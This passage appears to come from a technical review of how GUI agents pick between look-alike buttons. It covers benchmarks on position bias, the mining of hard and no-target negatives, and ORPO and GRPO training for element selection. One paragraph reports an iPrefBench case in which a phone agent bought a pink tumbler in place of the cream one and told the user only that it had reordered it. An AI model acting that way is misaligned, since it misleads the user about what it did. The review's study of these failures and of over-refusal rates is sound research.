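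They treat both drops as signs that the benchmark requires looking at the page. The second drop is weaker evidence, because accuracy with the wrong screenshot was still about two-thirds of normal. Most of the benchmark's pages come from a generator that always puts a toolbar at the top and a list on the left. The second list item is in nearly the same place on many pages, so even a model that reads the wrong page carefully may click the right spot. Testing for the shortcut requires pages with more varied layouts.

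### Swapping the right answer

Paired instructions use the same page but have different correct elements. GUI-Primitives, Jahin and Parvez's benchmark, has 497 such pairs covering seven relations, including left and right, inside and outside, and first and second in a list. Each pair has two candidate elements, and the target for each instruction is the distractor for the other.

A useful summary is the share of pairs in which the model gets both answers right. If its two answers were independent, this share would equal its accuracy squared, so a model with 30% accuracy would get both right in 9% of pairs. Nearly every model scored below its own accuracy squared, which means that a model that got one instruction right was more likely to get the other wrong. Ignoring the relation word would produce this pattern, but other things could too, because about half the pairs also differ in wording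 and many clicks missed both candidates.

Some of the signs that GPT-5 relied on a shortcut were an artefact of shrunken screenshots. Before the correction for shrinking, it seemed to click almost the same place for both instructions in 41% of the pairs with errors. The correction lowered this to the 24% given earlier.

Jahin and Parvez sorted the clicks of all 19 models by whether they hit the target, the other candidate or neither. The table leaves out the few answers without usable coordinates. Its last column counts only clicks that hit one of the two candidates, so guessing between them would give 50%.

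| Relation | Hit the target | Hit the other candidate | Hit neither | Chose the target when hitting either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside / outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |
| Visible / hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Nearest / farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
| Left / right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Above / below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
| First / second in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |

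The seventh relation is whether elements share a row or a column. Its result in the table's last column was 73% or 53%, depending on how strictly they matched clicks to candidates, so they draw no conclusion from it.

For most relations, when the models hit one of the candidates, they usually chose the correct one. The exception was the inside/outside relation, where they chose the target 55% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The flight page depends on this relation because the right button is the one inside the United card. If the same weakness affected flight cards, a model could find the word "United" but have no reliable way to pick the button that belongs to it, and would have to rely on another cue, such as position.

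The evidence for this is thin. Only 157 of nearly 2,700 attempts hit either candidate. When clicks near a candidate also counted, the share was 54% of 1,680 clicks, still close to an even split. All the inside/outside pages were artificial, and they reused just four reference elements. The task also differs from the flight page, because the model only has to tell whether an element is inside or outside one panel, whereas every "Select" button is inside some card and the model has to work out which.

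The pooled figures also include many weak models. On 185 items that human annotators had checked, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked one of the two candidates 62 times and chose the right one 60 times. GPT-5 clicked a candidate 57 times and chose the right one 54 times. Strong models may therefore choose well between two candidates even though they often miss both. However, these counts exclude the items where the click landed elsewhere, and those items may be harder.

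#### Marking the candidates

To separate finding the candidates from choosing between them, Jahin and Parvez drew a numbered mark on each candidate and asked the model for a number instead of a point. They shuffled the numbers so that "1" wasn't always correct.

| Model | Unmarked screenshot | Two marked candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas 7B | 10% | 52% |
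| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

The marks turned an open search into a choice between two options, so random guessing would score 50%. Against that baseline, only GPT-5 showed a clear ability to choose. OS-Atlas gained 42 points but still scored close to 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 50%, which is surprising because it chose correctly 60 times out of 62 without marks. The marks or the required answer format may have interfered.

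Marks can also interfere with a skill a model already has. Qwen2.5-VL could find the first or second list item 81% of the time without marks, but its accuracy fell by 32 points when they were added. A marked test is useful for finding out why a model fails, but its score doesn't predict how the model will do on an ordinary page, where the right answer and one distractor aren't already picked out.

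### How the two error counts fit together

Zhang and colleagues found that most wrong clicks hit an element, and Jahin and Parvez found that most clicks hit neither candidate. Both findings can be true because a page has many more elements than the two candidates in a pair. For example, if the candidates are the United and Delta buttons and a model clicks the "Select" button in a JetBlue card, Zhang and colleagues would count a click on a wrong element, and Jahin and Parvez would count a click on neither candidate.

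A model told to click the element to the left of "Save" may click the reference element, "Save", instead. On the relations where Jahin and Parvez checked for clicks on or close to the reference element, these made up 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's.

The two studies also used different models and pages. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested models trained specifically to locate interface elements, while most of the 19 models in GUI-Primitives are general-purpose and click less precisely. On the artificial pages, many of their clicks landed just outside the target. The real screenshots had much smaller targets, typically about 0.05% of the image area, and 96% of clicks there hit neither candidate.

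For the flight page, a test therefore has to record which "Select" button the model clicked, and separately how often it missed them all, rather than only count clicks on one chosen distractor.

### Scores for the newest models

Standard benchmarks leave little room for improvement. The best open models that Yuan and colleagues tested score 93% to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, and new models typically beat their predecessors by about one point. Scores are much lower on the look-alike elements in *AutoGUI-v2* and the relational instructions in GUI-Perturbed.

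None of these tests includes a frontier model from late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes that model as state of the art in computer use and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. These results are for whole tasks, and an agent can click the wrong "Select" button, notice the mistake, go back and still succeed, or choose every button correctly and fail for another reason. The score shows that the model is better at operating a computer, but not whether it favours the first match. Weaknesses that the tests found in GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.7 may have shrunk or disappeared since.

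### A protocol for identical buttons

The missing test needs pages with several identical buttons, only one of which is correct, and the correct button must appear equally often in every position. *PointerBench* (2026) already applies the same idea to generated spreadsheets, shifting their rows and columns so that a model can't learn to expect a given cell at the same place on the screen. A version for the flight page could work as follows.

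1. Build a results page with five cards. Give each card a different airline but the same departure time, layout and "Select" button, and make all five fit on one screen so that scrolling plays no part.
2. Make five versions of the page that differ only in the order of the cards, with each airline in each position once. Move whole cards so that every airline stays with its button.
3. Run five instructions on each version, one per airline. This gives 25 trials per page, five of them with the target in first place.
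4. Repeat this with many page designs, including products, hotels and table rows as well as flights.
5. For every trial, record which card's button the model clicked, or that it clicked none of them. Carry out any click that lands elsewhere in a card, in case it also selects the flight.

A model that always clicks the first button would be right in exactly 20% of trials. Real models are more likely to use the shortcut only some of the time. Suppose that a model reads the cards correctly in a share r of trials, clicks the first button in a share f, and picks one of the k buttons at random in the remaining share g. Then:

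```
accuracy, target first      = r + f + g/k
accuracy, target elsewhere  = r + g/k
difference                  = f
```

The difference between the two accuracies estimates how often the model uses the shortcut. With r = 75%, f = 15%, g = 10% and five cards, the model is right 92% of the time when the target is first and 77% of the time when it isn't. Its overall accuracy is 80% on the balanced test. On an ordinary test set where 60% of the targets come first, its overall accuracy would be 86%, and that score alone would not reveal the shortcut.

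This estimate assumes that the model reads every card equally well. If it reads later cards less carefully, accuracy will be higher when the target is first, even without a first-match rule. The wrong clicks help separate these two explanations. When the target isn't first, a random wrong click would land on the first card one time in k − 1, or 25% of the time with five cards. With 40 page designs there are 1,000 trials, and the target isn't first in 800 of them. The model in the example would click a wrong button in 184 of those 800. If those wrong clicks were random, 46 would be expected to land on the first card, but this model would make 136 there.

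The 25 trials on one page design resemble one another, so they provide less information than 25 trials on separate pages. Margins of error should come from resampling whole pages, as Yuan and colleagues did.

Other patterns in the wrong clicks suggest different faults.

| Where the wrong clicks go | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Mostly the first card | The model clicks the first match |
| Mostly the card just before the target | The model connects the airline's name to the button above it |
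| Evenly over the other cards | The model guesses |
| Mostly the same airline in every position | The model prefers that airline |
| Outside all the buttons | The model has trouble aiming or finding the buttons |

When the target is second, the first card is also the card just before it, so those trials can't distinguish the first two causes.

A few extra versions make the results easier to interpret. One has unique labels, such as "Select United" and "Select Delta". If a model succeeds on this version but fails with identical buttons, it can find and hit a button but can't connect it to its card. Another version hides the airline names, so there is no right answer and the clicks show what the model does when it can't read the cards. The two-weight model predicted that the habit would appear in this case. A third keeps the normal page but asks for "the first flight on the list". A model that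 avoids the first button here has replaced one position bias with another.

For an agent that reads both page code and a screenshot, one more version of the page shows whether it follows the code order or the screen order. The style rule `flex-direction: column-reverse` displays a column of cards in reverse code order. If the agent's wrong clicks then move to the bottom of the screen, it follows the code order, and if they stay at the top, it follows the screen order.

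## How to choose hard negatives

A model that clicks the first "Select" button needs training examples in which that click is wrong, but most elements on a page don't provide them. Suppose a results page has 200 operable elements, and five are "Select" buttons, one of them correct. A wrong element drawn at random has a 2% chance of being one of the other four. A random draw of 20 wrong elements misses all four about two times out of three, and consists mostly of menu links, filters and footer links.

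A model learns little from distractors that it already scores far below the target. In the two-weight model, the weight update from a pair is proportional to 0.5 when the target and the distractor have equal scores. When the target already scores 5 higher, as it might against a privacy-policy link, the update is proportional to 0.007, about 75 times smaller.

Peng and colleagues reject random sampling for this reason. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025) makes the same point about random boxes on a screenshot, and instead builds its training set from groups of annotated elements in the same screenshot. A user might want to click these elements, though they need not resemble the target. Choosing negatives by similarity in the page code or from the mistakes of existing models targets confusion more directly.

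### Similarity in the page code

Peng and colleagues built a training dataset called Triton, partly from Mind2Web's recorded tasks. To find hard negatives, their program compares every operable element e on the page with the target t:

```
S      = 0.6 × S_tree + 0.4 × S_attr
S_tree = 1 − TED(e, t) / max(|e|, |t|)
S_attr = |A(e) ∩ A(t)| / |A(e) ∪ A(t)|
```

TED is the tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one element's subtree into the other's. A subtree is the element plus everything inside it, and |e| is the number of nodes in that subtree. A(e) is the set of the element's class names, IDs, screen-reader labels and words. S_attr is the share of items in the two elements' combined set that appear in both. The 20 elements with the highest S become the hard negatives.

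The Delta button needs no edits to match the United button, so S_tree is 1 − 0/1 = 1. Both buttons have the class "btn-select" and the word "Select", so S_attr is 2/2 = 1 and S is also 1.

Suppose the United card also contains a "Details" link with its own class. Turning the link into a button takes one relabelling, so S_tree is 1 − 1/1 = 0. The two elements share none of their four attributes, so S_attr and S are also 0. The table adds two other buttons with their own classes.

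| Element | S_tree | S_attr | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Select" button in the Delta card | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Details" button in the United card | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Search" button at the top of the page | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Details" link in the United card | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values count only tags as nodes. Counting text as well would halve the two middle scores and leave the others unchanged.

The "Details" link gets the same score as a privacy-policy link, although a model that finds the right card could easily click "Details" by mistake. The "Search" button scores higher than both, even though it is far from any flight.

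All the "Select" buttons have the same score, 1. On a page with 31 flights, 30 wrong "Select" buttons are therefore tied for 20 places. The published algorithm sorts the elements by score and has no rule for ties, so the choice may depend on the order in which the program listed them. On a page with five flights, there are only four wrong "Select" buttons, and the other 16 places go to elements such as the "Search" button.

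Tree edit distance compares what is inside two elements, not where they are, so the Delta button would still score 1 if its card moved to the bottom of the page. It therefore doesn't measure nearness, although Peng and colleagues describe it that way and give adjacent list items as an example. Counting steps through the DOM wouldn't identify neighbours either, because the path from one button up to the list and down to a button in any other card has four steps. A developer who wants neighbouring cards has to compare their places in the list.

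The card's text is a more useful tiebreaker. For "Select the United Airlines flight departing at 10:00 AM", a Delta flight at ten and a United flight at two each differ from the target in one detail, while a Delta flight at two differs in both. The first two are harder to reject. Training needs both wrong-airline and wrong-time negatives, because if every negative were another airline's flight, the model could ignore the departure time.

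The full dataset has four parts:

| Part of Triton | Examples |
|---|---|
| Original Mind2Web data | 7,000 |
| Hard negatives from page code | 140,000 |
| No-target examples | 153,000 |
| Synthetic tasks on other pages | 290,000 |

Peng and colleagues describe the first part as 7,000 trajectories, but Mind2Web's training set has 1,009 tasks averaging 7.7 actions each, so the 7,000 must be single steps. Twenty negatives per step make up the 140,000 negatives.

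Fine-tuning on the expanded Mind2Web data instead of the original raised the step success rate from 36.3% to 42.0%. The expanded data was also about 40 times larger, and half of it consisted of no-target examples, so the gain doesn't show that choosing similar elements as negatives helps. A fair test would replace the 20 most similar elements with 20 random ones and change nothing else, but the paper's ablations don't include one.

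### Models' own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues start from what models actually click. Their source is Click100K, a collection of about 100,000 screenshots with instructions and marked targets, and they build each pair in four steps:

1. Two models, GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B, each click in response to the instruction.
2. A program matches each wrong click to the element that OmniParser-v2 detected there.
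3. The example stays only if both models chose the same wrong element.
4. Gemini 3.5 Flash looks at the screenshot and the instruction. It has to confirm that the marked target is right and that the models' choice is wrong.

This leaves 4,292 target–distractor pairs, less than 5% of the examples available. Zhang and colleagues add the same number of ordinary examples, drawn evenly from the collection's 86 subsets, to keep the training data varied.

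The fourth step matters because when two models choose the same element, it may be a tempting distractor, or the person who marked the target may have made a mistake.

The method works without page code and can find distractors that share little code with the target, such as an icon that models misread. But it finds only the mistakes that these two models share. If one clicks the first "Select" button and the other clicks the button just above the right one, the method discards the example, even though both models made position errors. Selecting by code similarity would have kept both buttons, whether or not any model confuses them with the target.

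Mistakes also become outdated as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore add as many as three more regions to each pair during training, choosing those that the model currently scores highest. In preference training, Peng and colleagues have the model answer each instruction five times and use the wrong answer it considers most probable as the negative.

The selected examples helped even when training did not use the distractors. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B only to reproduce the target's coordinates, its average accuracy over three benchmarks was 70.7% with random examples and 72.0% with the same number of selected ones. The average element error rate fell from 24.3% to 23.8%. Two other models gained 0.8 and 1.4 points in accuracy.

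The loss in these runs included no distractors, so the gain came from the choice of examples. The examples may have helped because they were difficult, because Gemini had checked half of the labels, or because the other half came evenly from all the subsets, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues, like Peng and colleagues, don't compare their distractors with random ones under the same loss.

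### Which negatives penalise "click the first"

Triton's flight pair doesn't penalise clicking the first match, because the distractor comes after the target. A pair rewards that rule directly if its target is the first button on the page, and penalises it directly if its distractor is. Other pairs have no direct effect on the rule. The table gives the expected numbers for four ways of forming one pair from each of 100 pages in the hypothetical dataset of five-card lists, where 60% of the targets come first.

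| Order of cards | Choice of negative | Pairs that reward the rule | Pairs that penalise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Any rival button | 60 | 10 |
| Original | First card whenever possible | 60 | 40 |
| Shuffled | Any rival button | 20 | 20 |
| Shuffled | First card whenever possible | 20 | 80 |

If the cards stay in their original order, choosing negatives carefully helps but can't balance the data, because a page whose target comes first has no earlier card to use as the negative. Shuffling the cards balances the data. Shuffling them and also favouring the first card as the negative overcorrects, and may teach the model to avoid the first button.

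If the developer has only saved screenshots and can't move the cards, dropping some pages has a similar effect. The developer can keep 40 of the 60 pages where the target comes first, discard the other 20, and pair the target with the first card on every page where the target comes later. This gives 40 pairs of each kind.

Mistakes have an advantage as hard negatives because when a model wrongly clicks the first match, the target must be further down the page. The resulting pair therefore always penalises the rule of clicking the first match. Pages where that rule works produce no pair. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their distractors come before the target, so the share of their pairs that penalise the rule is unknown.

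As in the test protocol, whole cards have to move. Shuffling for training needs some further care:

- The program should number the elements after the move. If the numbers travel with the cards, a target that used to be first keeps its low number and the shortcut survives in another form.
- Instructions such as "select the first flight on the list" need a new target after each shuffle.
- A page headed "cheapest first" no longer makes sense if its prices are out of order.

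Neither study tests balancing, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic. Peng and colleagues list no data augmentation for supervised fine-tuning, which suggests their pages kept the original order.

### When the negative is also correct

Suppose the flight site shows the ten o'clock United flight in a "Best flights" box at the top and again in the full list. Its buttons in both places open the same booking page, but the recording marks only the one the user clicked. The other button has S = 1, and Triton's algorithm excludes only the recorded element. A search for the most similar elements therefore ranks exact duplicates first among the wrong answers.

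Such duplicates are common. Yuan and colleagues clicked hundreds of points on each page of their two working sites and recorded the effects. On the code-hosting site, 15.1% of 4,970 targets had another element that did the same thing, as did 27.5% of 1,224 targets on the shop. The usual cause was a repeated link, such as when a product's picture and title both led to the same page.

Most equivalent elements are hard to identify in saved pages. Mind2Web's released pages omit link addresses, and Yuan and colleagues could identify an equivalent element for only 1.3% of 4,838 click steps. Peng and colleagues mine their negatives from the same collection, so they couldn't have filtered out repeated links by comparing addresses.

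Pairing two correct buttons as a positive and a negative can train the model to rely on irrelevant features, such as position. If both cards read "United" and "10:00 AM", the instruction doesn't distinguish them, so the model can lower its loss only by using such features. If people usually clicked the upper copy, the model learns to click the first match.

The one direct experiment found no measurable harm from rejecting clicks on elements equivalent to the marked target. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 1,589 items, 313 of which had at least one equivalent element. One reward counted only clicks inside the marked target, and the other also accepted the equivalents. Over three training runs with each reward, average accuracy differed by less than a quarter of a point on all four test sets.

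Every trained model got the right result on all 96 unseen items in which several matching elements did the same thing. The models chose the marked copy only 27% to 29% of the time, so they had evidently not learned to prefer it.

This result may not carry over to recordings of people's clicks, which may consistently favour one copy of a repeated link. Yuan and colleagues made test items from the page's elements, so each copy could be the marked target in a different item, and the errors could cancel. The experiment also used a reward for the model's own clicks, while a mined negative labels a particular element as wrong. The base model already got 92% of the repeated-link items right, which left little room for the better reward to help.

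Developers can remove many false negatives before training. On a working site, they can try both clicks and compare the results, as Yuan and colleagues do. Where the page code includes link addresses, comparing them catches repeated links. Otherwise, a second model can judge the pair, as in the fourth step of Zhang and colleagues' method. That step checks only the recorded distractor, but the method also adds three regions during training. These don't overlap the target or the recorded distractor, but no reviewer confirms that they are wrong.

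### How many negatives to use

Peng and colleagues tried different numbers of hard negatives per step. Their model's step success rate was highest with 20 and lower with 1 or 50. They attribute the drop at 50 to noise.

On a page with few look-alikes, a longer list of negatives mostly adds easier ones. Four rival "Select" buttons make up 20% of a list of 20 but only 8% of a list of 50. A longer list can also include more elements that are correct but not marked as correct. Peng and colleagues don't measure either effect, and they describe only one curve from one model, so 20 is a reasonable starting point rather than a general rule. Zhang and colleagues use at most four negatives per example.

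A fixed number of negatives also suits some pages better than others. A page with 30 identical buttons has plenty of useful negatives, while a login page may have none. Setting a minimum similarity, and accepting fewer than 20 elements when too few meet it, would avoid filling the list with easy negatives.

### Examples with no target

Some instructions match nothing on the page. A model that must always choose an element will then choose a wrong one, so developers add no-target examples, in which the right answer is to click nothing. Triton's 153,000 no-target examples, made by changing the instruction or the page, teach the model to answer "None".

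- In an entity swap, the instruction names something similar that is absent. "Buy iPhone 16" becomes "Buy iPhone 17" on a page that sells only the former.
- In an action mismatch, the instruction asks for an action that the page doesn't offer, such as "Click Register" where the only button is "Login".
- In a disabled-button example, the right control exists but doesn't work. Peng and colleagues show an out-of-stock games console with a greyed-out button and the instruction "Add this item to my cart".

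Entity swaps work best against the shortcut. If the instruction asks for a JetBlue flight and the page lists only United and Delta, every "Select" button is wrong, including the first. The example penalises a preference for any position, without shuffling. The model has to read the airline names to answer correctly. The "Register" example is easier because the model only has to check the button's label.

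An entity swap has to name something that is absent, but the JetBlue flight may be on the next page of results or below the visible part of the screen. An agent in the middle of a task might then need to scroll or search, and labeling the example "None" would teach it to give up too soon. The "None" label is safe when the instruction concerns only the current page and the model can see all of it.

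#### Giveaways

A model can also learn to recognise how developers made the negatives. If "iPhone 17" appears in training instructions only when it is absent from the page, the model can learn to answer "None" whenever an instruction contains that name. Developers can prevent this by using names that are correct targets on other pages. Erasing the target from a screenshot can leave a blank patch, which is another clue.

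Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, made more than 2.6 million no-target examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. They tested their models on OSWorld-G, a benchmark of desktop screenshots with 54 impossible instructions, such as opening Firefox when no Firefox icon is visible. The models refused only four of the 54 (7.4%), while the models they had started from refused none.

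One plausible reason for the small gain is that the negatives were too easy to reject. An unrelated screenshot often shows the wrong program altogether, so a model can reject it without looking for the requested element. In the test, the screenshot is plausible and only the element is missing. This remains a guess because Xie and colleagues didn't compare different ways of making the examples, but their result shows that having many examples is not enough.

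Changing one detail of the instruction while keeping the screenshot avoids that problem. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, build their ConflictGUI benchmark this way and keep the original instruction beside each altered one. The same screenshot appears with both answers, so a model can't tell from the page alone which is right. However, language models wrote the altered instructions, while the originals come from existing datasets, so a model trained on such pairs could still learn to tell them apart by their wording. Having the same language model rephrase the originals would reduce this risk.

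The disabled-button examples in Triton may have a more basic fault. Peng and colleagues want the model to treat the `disabled` attribute as a signal to stop, but that attribute isn't on the published list of seven that their cleaning program keeps. If the program follows that list, the model can't distinguish a button they disabled on purpose from a working one, and the training data would contain nearly identical inputs with different answers. The games-console page is an exception because its text also reads "Currently Unavailable".

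#### What agents do when nothing matches

ConflictGUI shows that agents rarely stop without help. Huang and colleagues took screenshots and instructions from three collections of phone tasks and had language models alter instructions so that each contained one conflict. Two people checked every result. In the cases closest to an entity swap, the agent should end the task because the instruction conflicts with the screen, for example by asking for a red button when all the buttons are blue.

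The next table shows the share of 874 such instructions where each agent stopped, and the share of 1,800 ordinary instructions where it acted correctly. For the columns marked "checked", a prompt also told the agent to verify that the instruction was possible before acting.

| Agent | Stopped | Stopped, checked | Acted correctly | Acted correctly, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI | 0.2% | 0.8% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
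| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 48.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 8B | 1.9% | 4.0% | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.4% | 22.7% | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 5.0% | 23.6% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 42.2% | 69.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.2% | 42.2% | 74.2% | 73.2% |

AgentCPM-GUI was the best at following ordinary instructions but the worst at stopping. Testing only on pages that contain a target can hide this weakness completely. Mind2Web can hide it too, because it consists of recorded actions on real elements. Peng and colleagues' score on it can fall when a model refuses too often, but it can't rise when the model refuses correctly.

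A prompt raised GPT-5 from 1% to 48% without hurting its performance on ordinary instructions, so it could often recognise the conflict but didn't act on it without the prompt. The same prompt barely changed the results for AgentCPM-GUI and UI-Venus, which were trained specifically to operate interfaces. No-target examples in training look more necessary for agents like these. Newer frontier models may stop more often than the ones in the table.

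Huang and colleagues also altered the agents' internal activations whenever these resembled those for a conflicting instruction. Together with the prompt, this raised UI-Venus's stopping rate from 2% to 67%, while its accuracy on ordinary instructions fell by 3.2 points. They needed 600 pairs of possible and impossible instructions to set this up. Small sets of closely matched pairs can therefore be useful, although this method doesn't train the model's weights.

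An agent may notice a conflict and still go ahead. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, describes an agent that had to reorder a cream-coloured tumbler. It noted that cream might be out of stock and that a pink version, "Rose Quartz", was selected. It tapped "Buy Now" anyway and told the user that it had reordered the tumbler, without mentioning that the new one was pink. Entity swaps in colour, size or date produce training examples of this kind.

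#### Refusing too often

No-target examples can also make a model refuse instructions it could have carried out. Peng and colleagues found that a moderate setting of 10 for the amount of no-target data consistently beat a setting of 50. At 50, the model became too cautious and missed real targets. They don't explain what the setting counts. It can't simply be the number of no-target examples per recorded step, since 153,000 examples for about 7,000 steps would be roughly 20 per step.

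*MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error without any training. It used several prompts to ask Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each of OSWorld-G's 54 impossible and 510 possible instructions was possible.

| Prompt | Refused impossible instructions | Refused possible instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Reasons first | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasons first, and "yes" if there is any sign that it's possible | 68.5% | 3.3% |
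| Reasons first, screenshot enlarged twofold | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Reasons first, screenshot enlarged threefold | 74.1% | 6.9% |

There were only 54 impossible instructions, so the gap between the best and worst refusal rates is about five cases. The differences in wrongful refusals were measured on many more instructions, and they matter more in practice because most instructions are possible. If one instruction in a hundred has no target, the prompt with the highest refusal rate would correctly refuse about 8 instructions in every thousand and wrongly refuse about 52.

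The errors also add up over a task. At the lowest rate in the table, 3.3% per step, an agent that checks every step would wrongly stop at least once in 29% of ten-step tasks, if the errors are independent.

A developer can limit this drawback by having the agent handle "None" differently depending on the step. At a "Select" button, where a wrong click is easy to undo, the agent might look further down the page before giving up. At "Buy Now", it might ask the user, since an unnecessary question does much less harm than ordering the wrong item.

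## How to train a model to prefer the target over its distractors

Supervised fine-tuning has no direct use for a hard negative, because its loss contains only the recorded answer:

```
loss = −log P(recorded answer)
```

Suppose a model reading the flight page gives a probability of 0.4 to button 17 (United), 0.3 to button 24 (Delta), and 0.3 to the rest of the page combined. The loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. It would be the same if the Delta button had almost no probability and a hundred harmless links shared the remaining 0.6.

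Fine-tuning still makes the Delta button less likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The model computes a raw score for every answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step lowers a wrong answer's raw score in proportion to its current probability. Here the downward push on button 24 is 0.3, as large as the push on all the other wrong answers combined. Fine-tuning therefore already lowers the score of the most likely distractor the most, but it can't give that mistake any extra weight.

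With longer answers, even this protection is weak. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small language model only on the preferred replies in a set of chat conversations, and the probability of the rejected replies rose as well. Both can rise because each reply is one of an enormous number of possible texts. An element number is one of only a few dozen options, so the result applies only partly to choosing an element. Both probabilities could still rise early in training, when a model first learns that the answer is some "Select" button and shifts probability from the menu links to both 17 and 24.

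### Triton: three stages of training

Peng and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, on all 590,000 Triton examples with the loss above, then apply ORPO and GRPO.

The paper does not explain how the 140,000 mined negatives are used in the fine-tuning stage, and the loss has no term for a wrong answer. The negatives may appear as options in a multiple-choice list, so that the model has to choose directly between the United and Delta buttons. The reward description mentions an answer such as "Option C", which fits this reading, but the sample input is a page with numbered elements. If each negative instead produced another copy of the same page with the same answer, training would treat the Delta button like any other wrong element on the page. The question matters because the next stage replaces the mined negatives with the model's own errors.

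#### ORPO on the model's own errors

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, adds a comparison between a right and a wrong answer to the fine-tuning loss. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of not giving it:

```
odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))
loss    = −log P(right) − λ × log σ( log( odds(right) / odds(wrong) ) )
```

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Peng and colleagues use λ = 0.1. With the probabilities from the flight page, the calculation is:

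```
odds(17)        = 0.4 / 0.6          = 0.667
odds(24)        = 0.3 / 0.7          = 0.429
odds ratio      = 0.667 / 0.429      = 1.56
σ(log 1.56)     = 1.56 / 2.56        = 0.61
comparison term = −log 0.61          = 0.50
whole loss      = 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.50  = 0.97
```

The comparison makes up only about 5% of the loss, but it increases the downward push on button 24's raw score by about a fifth, from 0.30 to 0.36. It changes the push on the other wrong answers by less than 1%.

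This example treats the element number as the whole answer. A real answer also contains words such as "Operation: Click", which are the same in the right and wrong answers. Hong and colleagues average the log-probability over all the tokens in an answer, so these shared words shrink the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores. Peng and colleagues' formula doesn't show whether they do the same.

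The wrong answer in each pair comes from only five attempts by the fine-tuned model, so the method trains mainly against frequent mistakes. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.3 appears at least once in 83% of sets of five attempts, but one with a probability of 0.02 appears in only about 10%. An answer also counts as incorrect if it names the right element with the wrong operation, and a pair with that kind of error doesn't train the model to tell elements apart.

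#### GRPO with a reward for the right element

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model again produces five answers to the same instruction, and a program gives each one a reward. Triton's reward has four parts:

| Part | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 | The answer has a valid element field and operation field |
| Element | 1.0 | The element is right |
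| Text | 0 to 1.0 | The element is right; points depend on how closely the text matches |
| Perfect match | 1.0 | The element is right and the text matches exactly |

In the paper's example, the recorded action is to type "Apple" into element 42. Typing "App" there scores 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.6. Typing "Apple" into element 99 scores 0.1, because an action on the wrong element keeps only the format points.

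Training then compares each reward with the others in its group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measure Twice, Click Once*, give the usual formula:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. On the flight page, a correct click presumably earns the full 3.1 points and a wrong one 0.1. If two of the five answers correctly name button 17, the mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 1.47, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82.

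A plain reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The graded reward therefore matters only when the model types text or breaks the format. The graded reward also treats all wrong elements alike, so a click on the Delta button gets the same advantage of −0.82 as a click on a footer link. But the model chooses the Delta button more often, so training penalises it more often.

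GRPO can fail to correct a firmly learned shortcut. If all five sampled answers are wrong, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the right choice. If a model clicks the first match with 99% probability on a page where that is wrong, five samples will include the right answer less than 5% of the time.

*InfiGUI-G1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the confidence trap. In its example, a model told to use the camera to search for an object keeps choosing the "Camera" icon instead of "Google Lens". The paper also reports results on ScreenSpot-Pro items that a 7-billion-parameter model had missed in all 16 attempts. The model got 10.8% of them right after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 17.4% when training let it propose several points per answer. *VISTA* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the answers in a group come from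 different views of the same page that all keep the target visible.

ORPO avoids this problem because the recorded answer is always the preferred answer in each pair, even if the model never produces it. This is a good reason to run ORPO before GRPO, as Peng and colleagues do.

#### What each stage added

The step success rate on Mind2Web was 47.6% after fine-tuning, 53.2% after ORPO and 58.7% after GRPO. With half the fine-tuning and the same later stages, the final score was 50.8%, so the later stages did not make up for the missing fine-tuning.

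Peng and colleagues credit ORPO with better discrimination and GRPO with better consistency, but GRPO may have improved discrimination more in their tests. Across the three test sets, element accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points with ORPO and by 4.9 to 6.9 points with GRPO. ORPO raised the step success rate by 2.4 to 7.9 points, more than it raised element accuracy, so much of its benefit may have come from better operations. The paper may average the two measures differently, because the ORPO model's step success rate is slightly higher than its element accuracy on two test sets. But GRPO's gain is also larger on a second average of element accuracy in the same table.

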